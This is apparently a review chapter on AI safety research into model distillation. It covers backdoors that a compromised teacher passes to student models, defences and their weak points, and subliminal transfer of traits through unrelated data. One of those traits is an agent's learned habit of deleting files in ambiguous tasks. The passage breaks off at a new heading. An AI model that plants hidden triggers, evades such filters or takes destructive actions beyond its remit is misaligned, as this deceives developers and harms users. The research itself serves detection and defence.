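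## Two backdoor experiments: hidden behaviour passed on by a compromised teacher

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word. An attacker can plant one by training the model to misbehave when the trigger is present and to behave well otherwise. Testers who don't know the trigger see only the good behaviour. If such a model becomes a teacher, its student may learn the backdoor along with the teacher's useful skills. The inheritance of reward hacks is still inferred from the loss, but two research groups measured the inheritance of backdoors in late 2026.

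There was some reason to expect that a student trained by on-policy distillation would not pick up the teacher's hidden behaviour. The student never sees the teacher's answers, and if it usually refuses harmful requests, it produces few harmful answers for the teacher to reward.

### A safety teacher with a hidden exception

In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (October), Luo, Qi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their two teachers, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, helped with 4 and 1 per cent of harmful requests respectively without the trigger, and with 88 and 94 per cent when it was present. The students were standard Qwen2.5 models without a backdoor.

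Each student answered 1,000 prompts from a public safety dataset and 10 to 100 prompts that contained the trigger. The teacher scored the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, and nobody gave the student a harmful answer to copy. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests, with and without the trigger, that each student helped with after eight passes over the prompts.

| Teacher and student | Before | 1% triggered prompts | 3% | 5% | 10% |
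|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion to 3 billion | 32.5 / 33.0 | 2.4 / 2.3 | 66.1 / 3.5 | 73.7 / 3.9 | 75.4 / 4.9 |
| 7 billion to 7 billion | 16.2 / 16.5 | 1.4 / 0.5 | 49.7 / 0.1 | 82.7 / 0.3 | 74.0 / 0.5 |
| 3 billion to 1.5 billion | 24.9 / 26.0 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 20.1 / 0.8 | 98.4 / 1.9 |
| 7 billion to 3 billion | 32.5 / 33.0 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 7.3 / 0.0 | 52.3 / 0.5 |

When 3 per cent of the prompts (30 prompts) contained the trigger, the distillation would have passed an ordinary safety test. The 3-billion-parameter student went from helping with a third of harmful requests to helping with 3.5 per cent, but its rate on the same requests with the trigger doubled. The 7-billion-parameter student almost stopped helping with ordinary harmful requests, while its rate on triggered ones tripled.

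Students smaller than their teachers needed more triggered prompts. The rates don't rise steadily with exposure, so the individual figures are imprecise. For example, the 7-billion-parameter student's rate fell from 83 per cent at 5 per cent exposure to 67 per cent at 7 per cent exposure.

Ten triggered prompts had no visible effect after eight passes. When Luo and colleagues continued to 16 passes, the triggered rate reached 67 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter student and 27 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter one, but stayed near zero in students smaller than their teachers. At higher exposure, longer training also raised the rate in smaller students. At 3 per cent exposure, the 1.5-billion-parameter student went from 0.8 per cent after eight passes to 81 per cent after 16, so even a tester who knew the trigger would have seen little sign of the backdoor halfway through training.

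These rates measure the student's willingness to help more than the quality of its help. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. In two examples from the paper, the student agrees to assist with a crime, but its advice is mostly gibberish.

### Stronger transfer than with offline distillation

In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (November 2026), Fu, Zheng and colleagues tested four teacher-student pairs of Llama and Qwen models. The largest pair had a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The students made one pass over about 10,000 prompts, with a loss that compared the teacher's and student's full probability distributions. When about 50 of the prompts (0.5 per cent) contained triggers, the students helped with 31.7 to 71.7 per cent of triggered harmful requests, depending on the pair.

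The student was smaller than its teacher in three of the four pairs, so the resistance Luo and colleagues saw in their smaller students doesn't seem to be general. The different losses may partly explain the contrast, because a list of the student's top 16 tokens can leave out a word that the teacher strongly prefers.

The researchers then compared on-policy distillation with three offline methods, which train the student on fixed answers written by the teacher. Teacher and student were both 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and 2 per cent of the prompts contained the trigger. The false-trigger rate is the share of harmful requests that the student helped with when the trigger was absent.

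| Method | Triggered rate | False-trigger rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 89.2 ± 8.8 | 15.8 ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 |
| Offline, imitating the teacher's text | 56.7 ± 10.4 | 6.7 ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 |
| Offline, forward KL | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 |
| Offline, reverse KL | 53.3 ± 2.9 | 16.7 ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 |

The scores are consistent with three runs of 40 test requests each, in which case each answer would be worth 2.5 points. Even so, on-policy distillation's 27-point lead over the best offline method is well beyond the variation between runs. Part of that lead arises because the on-policy student was also more willing to help without the trigger. Subtracting the false-trigger rates reduces the lead to 20 points, but the false-trigger rate varied so much that its true value is uncertain.

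The most informative comparison is with offline reverse KL, which uses the same objective but trains the student on the teacher's text instead of its own. Switching to the student's own text doubled the difference between triggered and ordinary behaviour. This is surprising because the teacher's answers to triggered prompts must mostly have been harmful, so the offline students were trained on direct examples of the hidden behaviour. A plausible explanation, which also accounts for the advantage of on-policy distillation in teaching useful skills, is that the student gets corrections on the answers it would actually give, in this case refusals.

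Behaviours other than harmful compliance also passed on. The group used teachers that, when triggered, reversed the label in a sentiment test, wrote like a pirate or recommended a particular animal. At 2 per cent exposure, the label reversal appeared in more than 90 per cent of triggered cases for every pair, and the pirate style in 69 to 77 per cent.

### How a refusal can teach compliance

Fu and colleagues tested whether the triggered rate rose because the teacher reinforced harmful answers that the student occasionally wrote by chance. They deleted all harmful answers before the teacher scored the rest, but the rate still rose with exposure, much as it had without the filter.

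The teacher's scores for harmless answers also carry the backdoor. Suppose the first word of an answer determines whether the model refuses or complies, with the following invented probabilities.

| | Ordinary harmful request | Same request with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher refuses | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Teacher complies | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Student refuses | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Student complies | 0.001 | 0.001 |
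| Teacher signal if the student refuses | −0.01 | −2.30 |
| Teacher signal if the student complies | +2.30 | +6.80 |

The student refuses both requests, so the filter keeps both answers. Training penalises the refusal heavily on the triggered request but hardly at all on the ordinary one, so refusal becomes less likely only when the trigger is present. The lost probability has to go to complying. The full-vocabulary loss also directly compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the word for complying, even though the student never wrote it.

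As with the reasoning methods that Nemotron 3 Ultra rarely chose, the update is tiny at first. With two possible words and Q for the student's probability of complying, the full-vocabulary update to the logit for complying is

Q × (1 − Q) × (signal for complying − signal for refusing)

On the triggered request, this update is 0.001 × 0.999 × 9.10, or about 0.009, before multiplying by the learning rate. Once the student complies 10 per cent of the time, the update is 0.40, more than 40 times larger. A backdoor can therefore seem absent for many updates and then appear quickly, as it did in the students with ten triggered prompts.

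Luo and colleagues describe a similar process for top-k lists. A word outside the student's list gets no direct feedback. It gains probability only when other words lose it, and its share is proportional to its current probability. Once the word enters the list, the teacher can reward it directly. In the 3-billion-parameter student with ten triggered prompts, agreement with the teacher's word choices on triggered requests rose slowly for eight passes and then faster, along with the triggered rate. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two could rise together for some other reason.

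Fu and colleagues tested the cause by changing the teacher's feedback. They paired each triggered prompt with one that had the same meaning but no trigger, averaged the teacher's log probabilities for the two and used the result as the target for both. In the example, this gives a target of 77 per cent refusal and 23 per cent compliance with or without the trigger. The difference between triggered and ordinary behaviour fell almost to zero in all four pairs of models.

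In another test they kept the size of the teacher's probability differences but reversed their direction for half of the pairs. This weakened the backdoor and in some settings reversed it, so the student behaved worse without the trigger than with it. To learn the backdoor, a student evidently needs a difference consistently tied to the trigger. These interventions are good evidence that the teacher's probabilities carry the backdoor. Averaging is a poor defence, however, because the averaged teacher in the example would also comply with 23 per cent of ordinary harmful requests.

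### Clipping the signal and rewriting the prompt

Luo and colleagues tried to slow the backdoor with a method they call Lazy Defense, which uses only the sampled token and limits how positive or negative its signal can be. It needs no knowledge of the trigger because the same limits apply to every prompt. These are the triggered rates in some of their experiments.

| Teacher and student | Triggered prompts | Passes | Top 16 | Sampled token | Sampled token, clipped |
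|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion to 3 billion | 3% | 8 | 66.1 | 35.7 | 14.0 |
| 3 billion to 3 billion | 3% | 12 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 47.7 |
| 3 billion to 3 billion | 5% | 12 | 67.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| 3 billion to 1.5 billion | 5% | 16 | 96.1 | 80.4 | 20.2 |
| 7 billion to 7 billion | 5% | 8 | 82.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Clipping delayed the backdoor considerably in some settings and made no difference in others. It leaves the sign of the signal unchanged, so the student still moves towards the teacher's behaviour. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop training. The students still refused ordinary harmful requests, but the experiments measured only safety, so the effect of clipping on other skills is unknown.

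Ma and colleagues and NVIDIA already limit the teacher signal to keep training stable. In the example, a cap at ±5 would leave the −2.30 penalty for refusing unchanged, while NVIDIA's bounded signal would shrink it to −0.20. The bounded signal should therefore slow the backdoor more than the cap would, but neither group tested this.

Fu and colleagues' defence, Difference Gated Distillation, checks for the probability difference directly. A program replaces unusual words in the prompt with synonyms, and the teacher scores the student's answer under both the original and the rewritten prompt. Where the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the scores for the rewritten prompt. They compared this with four older defences, using the same Llama models and 2 per cent exposure.

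| Defence | Triggered rate | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 ± 8.8 | 15.8 ± 13.8 |
| Difference Gated Distillation | 15.0 ± 2.5 | 5.0 ± 2.5 |
| ONION (removes out-of-place words) | 30.8 ± 8.8 | 21.7 ± 3.8 |
| Fine-mixing (blends in a clean model's weights) | 40.8 ± 6.3 | 23.3 ± 3.8 |
| Fine-pruning (removes suspect neurons) | 50.8 ± 8.0 | 25.0 ± 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 55.0 ± 9.0 | 31.7 ± 5.2 |

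The new defence gave by far the lowest rates, but the student still helped with triggered requests three times as often as with ordinary ones.

The method also lowers the student's general ability, because harmless rewording changes the teacher's probabilities too. At the chosen threshold of 0.0025, the student scored 71.3 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and 59.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With a threshold eight times higher, it scored 78.1 and 64.3, but its triggered rate was 40 per cent. The teacher also has to process every answer twice. The method depends on a synonym deactivating the trigger, so it would probably miss a backdoor tied to a topic or a writing style.

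A student's backdoor can respond to different inputs than its teacher's, which makes the student hard to test even when the teacher's trigger is known. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied offline distillation of a harmless backdoor that made models refuse ordinary requests. Some teachers reacted to unrelated strings of letters almost as often as to the real trigger, while their students were more selective. Other students reacted to a wider range of strings than their teachers. Some teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in the prompt, but their students responded only in the positions where it had appeared in their own training data, so a test based on the teacher's behaviour could miss the student's backdoor.

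Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, including strings that resemble the trigger. Luo and colleagues did not test such strings, so their students may have learned to react to any odd addition to a prompt.

### What the attacks require

Both groups deliberately built backdoored teachers and put the trigger into the distillation prompts. Song and Zheng stress that the October attack needs both the backdoored teacher and the trigger in the prompts, and is not evidence that backdoors form when the teacher and data are clean. The largest student in either study had 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of MiMo-V2-Flash or Nemotron 3 Ultra.

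An attacker might meet both conditions by publishing a useful model together with a set of prompts for distilling it. Developers who train their own specialists are less exposed, but many buy or download training data. If a developer reuses a dataset that planted a backdoor in a specialist, this time for distillation, it could also supply the triggered prompts.

A backdoor may pass to students even when their training prompts don't contain its trigger. In Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues' *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the backdoor again made models refuse ordinary requests, and the students were shown no examples of it. Students trained on the teacher's text picked up almost none of this behaviour, but those trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused up to 85.5 per cent of triggered prompts. The highest rate came from a trigger designed to survive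 distillation, though three ordinary triggers still led to refusal rates of 6.5 to 46 per cent when the students trained on general instructions.

Sumit and colleagues found no transfer in the same situation, although their students also learned from the teacher's probabilities. Their scoring method may explain some of the disagreement. They counted only refusals in the exact words the teacher had learned, while Mansurov and colleagues used a language model as a judge. When Mansurov and colleagues counted exact wording, every student scored zero, including the one that the judge scored at 85.5 per cent, because the students had learned to refuse in different words from the teacher's.

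Both studies used offline distillation, so they don't establish whether a backdoor would pass to the student in on-policy distillation when the prompts contain no triggers. However, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment, a general trait, can pass to the student without a trigger under on-policy distillation.

### One compromised teacher among several

The experiments by Luo et al. and Fu et al. used one teacher at a time, so the effect of having several has to be inferred. If prompts are routed by domain, a compromised specialist can pass on its backdoor only through the prompts it scores. Suppose ten specialists each score a tenth of the prompts, and the trigger appears at random in 2 per cent of all prompts. The compromised specialist then scores only a tenth of the triggered prompts, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Clean teachers score the other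 1.8 per cent and penalise the student if it starts to show the backdoor behaviour on them. Transfer should therefore be much slower than with a single teacher.

An attacker who supplies the data for one domain can avoid this dilution, because the specialist trained on that data is then the only teacher that scores answers to the triggered prompts. The worst case would be a compromised teacher that scores every safety prompt, as the alignment expert does in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, because it would teach both the refusals and the exception to them. Specialists in these pipelines are also usually the same size as the student and share its ancestor, and Luo and colleagues found that transfer took the fewest triggered prompts in that setting.

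Averaging the teachers would weaken the backdoor but not remove it. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, prove that a student trained to stay close to several teachers keeps part of a change that only one of them has learned. In the earlier example, a clean teacher complies with the triggered request 1 per cent of the time and the compromised one 90 per cent. With reverse KL and equal weights, the student's target compliance rate is 23 per cent with one clean teacher and one compromised, and 2 per cent with nine clean teachers and one compromised.

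Narang and colleagues propose stricter rules, one of which keeps a change from the starting model only if every teacher has moved in the same direction. If the clean teachers still comply 1 per cent of the time, as the starting model did, this rule returns the target to 1 per cent. However, the rule requires that several teachers have learned the same skill from independent data. In multi-teacher distillation, the mathematics specialist may be the only teacher that has learned a particular method, so the rule would discard the method along with the backdoor. A developer could train several specialists per domain on data from different suppliers, but this would cost much more.

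Routing by each teacher's apparent expertise could make matters worse. Sun and colleagues give more weight to teachers that have moved further from the common starting model, but this distance doesn't distinguish real expertise from planted behaviour. A backdoored teacher is likely to have moved a long way on triggered prompts. Each teacher's score is its distance divided by its usual distance, and its weight is proportional to a power of that score. If the backdoored teacher scores 3, two clean teachers score 1 each, and the power is 2, the backdoored teacher gets 9/11 of the total weight, or 82 per cent.

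A backdoor could also enter the student through the fine-tuning that NVIDIA and Reflection use before distillation, because a poisoned example from a teacher's training data could reach the student with its bad answer intact. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, 150 poisoned examples were enough to give some Llama and Gemma students a backdoor without any teacher. Checking only the specialists would not prevent this.

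## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data

Both backdoor experiments put a trigger into the distillation prompts. A student can pick up a general trait, such as a fondness for owls or a willingness to give harmful advice, without a trigger and from text that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered and named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In their experiments, it appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model, and developers usually make their specialists from a common model.

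### Owls in number sequences

Cloud and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) saying that it loved owls. This teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed any list that was incorrectly formatted or contained words. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked for its favourite animal without using the system prompt. The student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. A control student, trained on numbers from the model without the owl prompt, did not develop the preference.

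Code and step-by-step reasoning also passed on traits. For code, the filter dropped every answer that contained the animal's name, and a language model then checked for subtler references. Students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned whether they trained on its numbers, code or reasoning.

When teacher and student came from different base models, the student did not pick up the preference. The numbers therefore seemed to carry traces of one particular model's weights rather than a signal that any model could learn from. Shuffling the numbers across the teacher's answers sharply reduced the effect, so their order also mattered.

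### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for the simplest case, in which teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step, which changes its weights by d. If the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, the resulting change in its weights cannot point away from d.

The derivation is short if the outputs depend linearly on the weights, as they nearly do for small changes. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. At the start, the outputs of teacher and student differ by J d. If the student minimises half the squared difference, gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by

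u = η Jᵀ J d

and the overlap with the teacher's own movement is

d · u = η × (J d) · (J d) = η ‖J d‖²

The squared length of J d can't be negative. If the models don't differ on these inputs, J d is zero and the student doesn't move. Otherwise, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. The KL divergence adds a weighting matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the result still can't be negative. The argument doesn't depend on where the text came from, so it also covers the first step of on-policy distillation, though only on average if the teacher scores sampled tokens.

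If the teacher's step came from training on a trait, such as praising owls, then d points in the direction that lowers the loss on that trait fastest. A student step that overlaps with d also lowers that loss slightly, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has a different matrix in place of Jᵀ, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be negative.

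### Why many steps are different

"Closer to the teacher" refers to all the weights together, and a real teacher has changed in many ways. Suppose one weight controls number formatting, another controls fondness for owls, and the teacher's training changed them by d = (3, 1). If an input has J = (1, −1), the outputs differ by 3 − 1 = 2. With η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.2, −0.2). Its distance from the teacher falls from 3.16 to 3.05, but its owl weight moves away from the teacher's.

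The derivation also uses gradients at the shared starting point, but the gradients may differ after the student's first step. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the update for each weight separately, which can break the inequality.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured subliminal learning over a whole training run. They repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55.3 per cent of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

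At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the distillation gradient with the gradient for recognising digits. The two overlapped positively on 78 per cent of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from every update, accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. A very small but fairly consistent overlap was therefore enough to teach the skill. This is strong evidence about a small network, but language models are far larger and their traits are less clearly defined.

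### Transfer through the student's own text

The student in the owl experiment copied text from its teacher, which doesn't happen in on-policy distillation. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether preferences still pass on. They fine-tuned each teacher on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how much people love a certain animal. The students, mostly copies of Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) or its variants, continued the openings of ordinary documents. The loss was the full-vocabulary reverse KL, and training excluded any continuation that named an animal or used a related word. Control students learned from teachers trained on similar documents without animals.

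After 5,024 samples, the probability of the target animal was higher than in the controls by a median of 0.09 to 0.31, depending on the animal. These medians peaked at 0.16 to 0.43, after 20,000 to 60,000 samples.

The students' text had almost nothing to do with animals, but the full-vocabulary loss still compared the two models' probabilities for "bear" at every position. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal names from the loss. Transfer fell sharply, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model. Much of the on-policy effect therefore comes from feedback on words that name the trait, so it is easier to explain than the effect with numbers.

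Scoring only the sampled token blocks that direct route unless the student writes the word. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports that misalignment still passed to the students. The teachers were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, trained to give harmful advice or criticism about medicine or sport, and the students started from the same original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The original model's rate was 6.7 per cent and the teachers' average was 83.3 per cent.

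| Training prompts | Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | On-policy distillation, sampled token | Matching full distributions on teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests on many topics | 57.6 | 67.2 | 71.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 25.6 | 24.5 | 31.8 |

The students saw about six times as many mathematics problems as general requests, but the mathematics problems passed on much less misalignment. A mathematics specialist with an undesirable trait may therefore be less dangerous than a chat specialist with the same trait, because its prompts give the trait less chance to affect the feedback. It would still pose some risk, since the misalignment rate with mathematics problems rose well above the original model's.

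Filtering misaligned answers out of the rollouts before each update removed 15 to 20 per cent of the samples, but the student ended up about as misaligned as without the filter. The teacher's probabilities also mattered more than which model wrote the text. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a student whose teacher was misaligned in medical tutoring gave misaligned answers 52.8 per cent of the time after training on that teacher's text. The rate was 51.7 per cent when a different misaligned model wrote the text and the same teacher scored it.

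### A habit of deleting things

An agent's bad habits can do more damage than a preference for an animal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (April 2026), Dang, Xie and Younis trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or account was correct. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing records. The researchers filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

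The team tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, which it could delete or handle less drastically. They also let agents use the tools over several turns in a simulated environment. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

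| | Destructive first action, single turn | Destructive first action, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the single-turn effect was unrelated to deletion, because training on short plans taught every student, including the controls, to commit to one action immediately. That part nearly vanished when the agents could investigate first, but the student of the deletion-prone teacher remained far more destructive than either control.

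The size of the effect is uncertain, as three training runs gave single-turn rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent. The filter may itself have passed on information, since it kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans in those runs and removed every plan for some prompts. However, the habit also transferred between copies of larger models, where the filter kept most of the data. Explicit prohibitions still worked in nearly every test. A teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase did not pass on the habit, though it had learned it less firmly.

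Dang and colleagues used offline fine-tuning throughout. The closest risk in multi-teacher distillation is the warm-up on specialists' data.

### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

Most of these experiments trained only a small LoRA adapter, not the model's own weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports subliminal learning only with LoRA training. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights may face little risk from it.

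Blank and colleagues explain the effect using steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that push a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations. They measured how the prompt "You love cats" shifted the teacher's activations on average, and found that training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers used for training eliminated nearly all of the effect. Replacing the corresponding part of the student's activations with the original model's removed more than half of the trait. When the vector for an animal could not change the model's stated preference, the preference for that animal also failed to transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a related account, in which small biases in the teacher's samples gradually push the student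 along a direction associated with the trait.

Tang and colleagues question part of this explanation. Across 102 teachers, how well a vector steered the student no longer predicted transfer once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. They also found that number frequencies alone could carry much of the signal. Synthetic lists that copied only how often the teacher produced each number preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models, so the signal may take different forms in different models.

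Across the studies, LoRA makes subliminal learning easier but isn't essential. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect with explicit penalties that limit how far training changes the model.

| Study | Training method | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | LoRA | yes |
| | all weights | no |
| Tang and colleagues, number sequences | LoRA | yes |
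| | all weights, Adam-type optimiser | no |
| | all weights, plain gradient descent | yes, but weaker |
| Feng and colleagues | all weights | typically absent |
| | LoRA or explicit penalties | often strong |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | LoRA | yes |
| Dang and colleagues | LoRA | yes |
| Kitkana and Arora | small network without LoRA, Adam | yes |

Blank and colleagues also reported that plain gradient descent does not work. Tang and colleagues got it to work by raising the learning rate several hundredfold, so the earlier failure was probably due to the settings. When they succeeded by training all the weights, the training also made the students noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

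A trait can be present in the data even when the student doesn't learn it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the teacher's trait from number sequences that had no effect on the student under standard training. When they trained only the student's embedding matrix (the table that turns tokens into numbers) or added tokens to its system prompt, some of these students did acquire the trait. Whether a student acquires a trait may therefore depend on how it was trained.

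Large developers usually update all the weights with an Adam-type optimiser, which produced no transfer with 10,000 number sequences. Combining this kind of training with on-policy distillation is the case most relevant to them, but also the least tested. Both the misalignment results and the main on-policy experiments on animal preferences used LoRA, so they don't show whether on-policy feedback would produce transfer when all the weights are updated. Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthens transfer, and multi-teacher distillation can involve tens of thousands of long rollouts.

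### The role of a shared ancestor

Developers of multi-teacher systems usually branch the specialists from one checkpoint, often the same one that becomes the student. Each specialist starts with good general abilities and shares the student's tokeniser, so it can score the student's tokens directly. Ma and colleagues found that a related specialist can also teach better than a much larger model.

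Shared ancestry also satisfies the theorem's conditions, at least at the start of distillation. Reviews such as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeat the original finding that traits don't pass between models with different origins. Tang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by varying the initial weights, the training data and the architecture. The table shows how often a student trained on number sequences preferred the target animal more than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

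| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer through numbers is far stronger when the models share an ancestor, though it can happen without one. The specialists and student in a multi-teacher pipeline usually descend from the same fully trained model, so the first row is the closest to their situation. Dang and colleagues likewise found some transfer of the deletion habit from Llama to Qwen, where it rose by 9.3 percentage points (from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent), compared with 34.3 points between copies of the same Llama model.

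Sharing a base model mattered much less in on-policy distillation. The preference for bears passed between models with different bases in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher had a stronger effect than one made from the student's own base model. This is probably because the student learns the preference directly from the teacher's probabilities for animal words, so it doesn't need to share the teacher's hidden associations. Choosing an unrelated teacher would therefore lose the practical benefits of a shared base model without reliably preventing unwanted transfer.

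Subliminal learning concerns traits that each specialist picks up after branching from the common checkpoint, such as a reward hack. It doesn't include traits already present in the checkpoint, because the student has those before distillation begins.

### Several teachers

No published experiment seems to have tested subliminal learning with several teachers that have different traits. The theorem covers only one teacher at a time, so it doesn't settle what would happen. Suppose a second specialist has moved by e from the shared starting point and scores other prompts, with a matrix K in place of J. The student's first update from this teacher is η Kᵀ K e. The dot product of that update with the first specialist's movement, d, is η × (K d) · (K e), which can be negative. The second teacher may therefore cancel some of what the first one passes on.

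A frozen copy of the starting model should be especially useful here. If the student has already moved by s, the copy's update is −η Kᵀ K s, which in the linearised case can never push the student further in the direction of s. How much of a trait the copy removes depends on whether its prompts reveal the trait. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that an aligned teacher brought misaligned students back almost to the original model's level, which is some evidence that clean teachers are effective. But that teacher was used after the harmful training, not alongside a teacher that was still passing the trait on. If several specialists have independently learned the same bad habit, there may be little to cancel it.

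The closest experiment to multi-teacher distillation used one teacher with two traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told a teacher that it loved two colours and trained a student on numbers the teacher generated. They chose 50 pairs of colours with similar effects on the model's activations and 50 with opposing effects. In 58 per cent of the opposing pairs, but only 22 per cent of the similar pairs, the student's preference rose above the control for one colour and fell below it for the other. Traits from different specialists might interact in the same way, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because it used two instructions in one prompt instead of two separately trained models.

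### Countermeasures

Several defences are meant to limit how far the student changes. In liminal training, a penalty keeps the student's predictions close to the original model's at first and then gradually fades. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this could suppress the transfer of a teacher's habit of answering in French while keeping much of the intended improvement in mathematics. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, it mostly delayed subliminal learning, and the student's final accuracy fell only from 55.3 to 49.0 per cent.

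Feng and colleagues found that penalties could make subliminal learning stronger, so the type and timing of the penalty must matter. A penalty that keeps the student near its starting point may strengthen subliminal learning because the theorem is a good approximation there. Removing the part of each update that overlaps with the trait worked much better in the digit experiment, but it requires a way to measure the trait in advance.

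Other methods look for an unknown trait before the student learns it. SALVE, by Hu and colleagues, searches for a system prompt that would explain the teacher's data. It optimises a string of numbers that takes the place of the prompt, has the model put this string into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. It produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 searches on number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The method suits traits that came from a prompt, but a habit that a specialist learned through reinforcement learning may be harder to express as one. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to discover and prevent the transfer of unknown traits.

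Developers who train their own specialists can test them directly. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations, because their filters missed the signal. An additional language-model auditor removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the student still picked up the habit. Testing only the teacher isn't enough either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer an animal about equally strongly, but the students picked up the preference to very different degrees, depending on whether the animal appeared near the start or the end of the teachers' training documents.

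Tests of the student also need to cover more than the trait found in the teacher. Zhao and Zhong compared 30 possible preferences at a time, and in 75 per cent of cases a different preference increased more in the student than the teacher's own did. For example, a teacher that preferred vermilion produced a student with a much stronger preference for red.

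## Distilling an unlearned model: whether suppressed capabilities carry over

A student can pick up traits that its teacher's text doesn't reveal, but it may not learn skills that the teacher still has but no longer shows. Developers would welcome that omission for dangerous skills, such as helping people make weapons. Whether the student learns these hidden skills depends largely on where its starting weights came from.

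A capability can go unnoticed because it is suppressed, conditional or untested. If training has suppressed a capability, the model fails at the task, but its weights still hold most of what the task requires, and a little further training brings the skill back. A conditional capability needs no retraining, because the model shows it whenever the input meets a certain condition. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. Qwen models were trained to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name, and they did so for 95.5 per cent of such prompts and never otherwise. An untested capability is one the model would show if given the task, but nobody has checked for it.

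More varied prompts will reveal many untested skills and some conditional ones, but they can all miss a suppressed skill. Researchers look for suppressed skills with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune a copy of the model on the task and measure how fast it improves.

### Imitating a model that never had the skill

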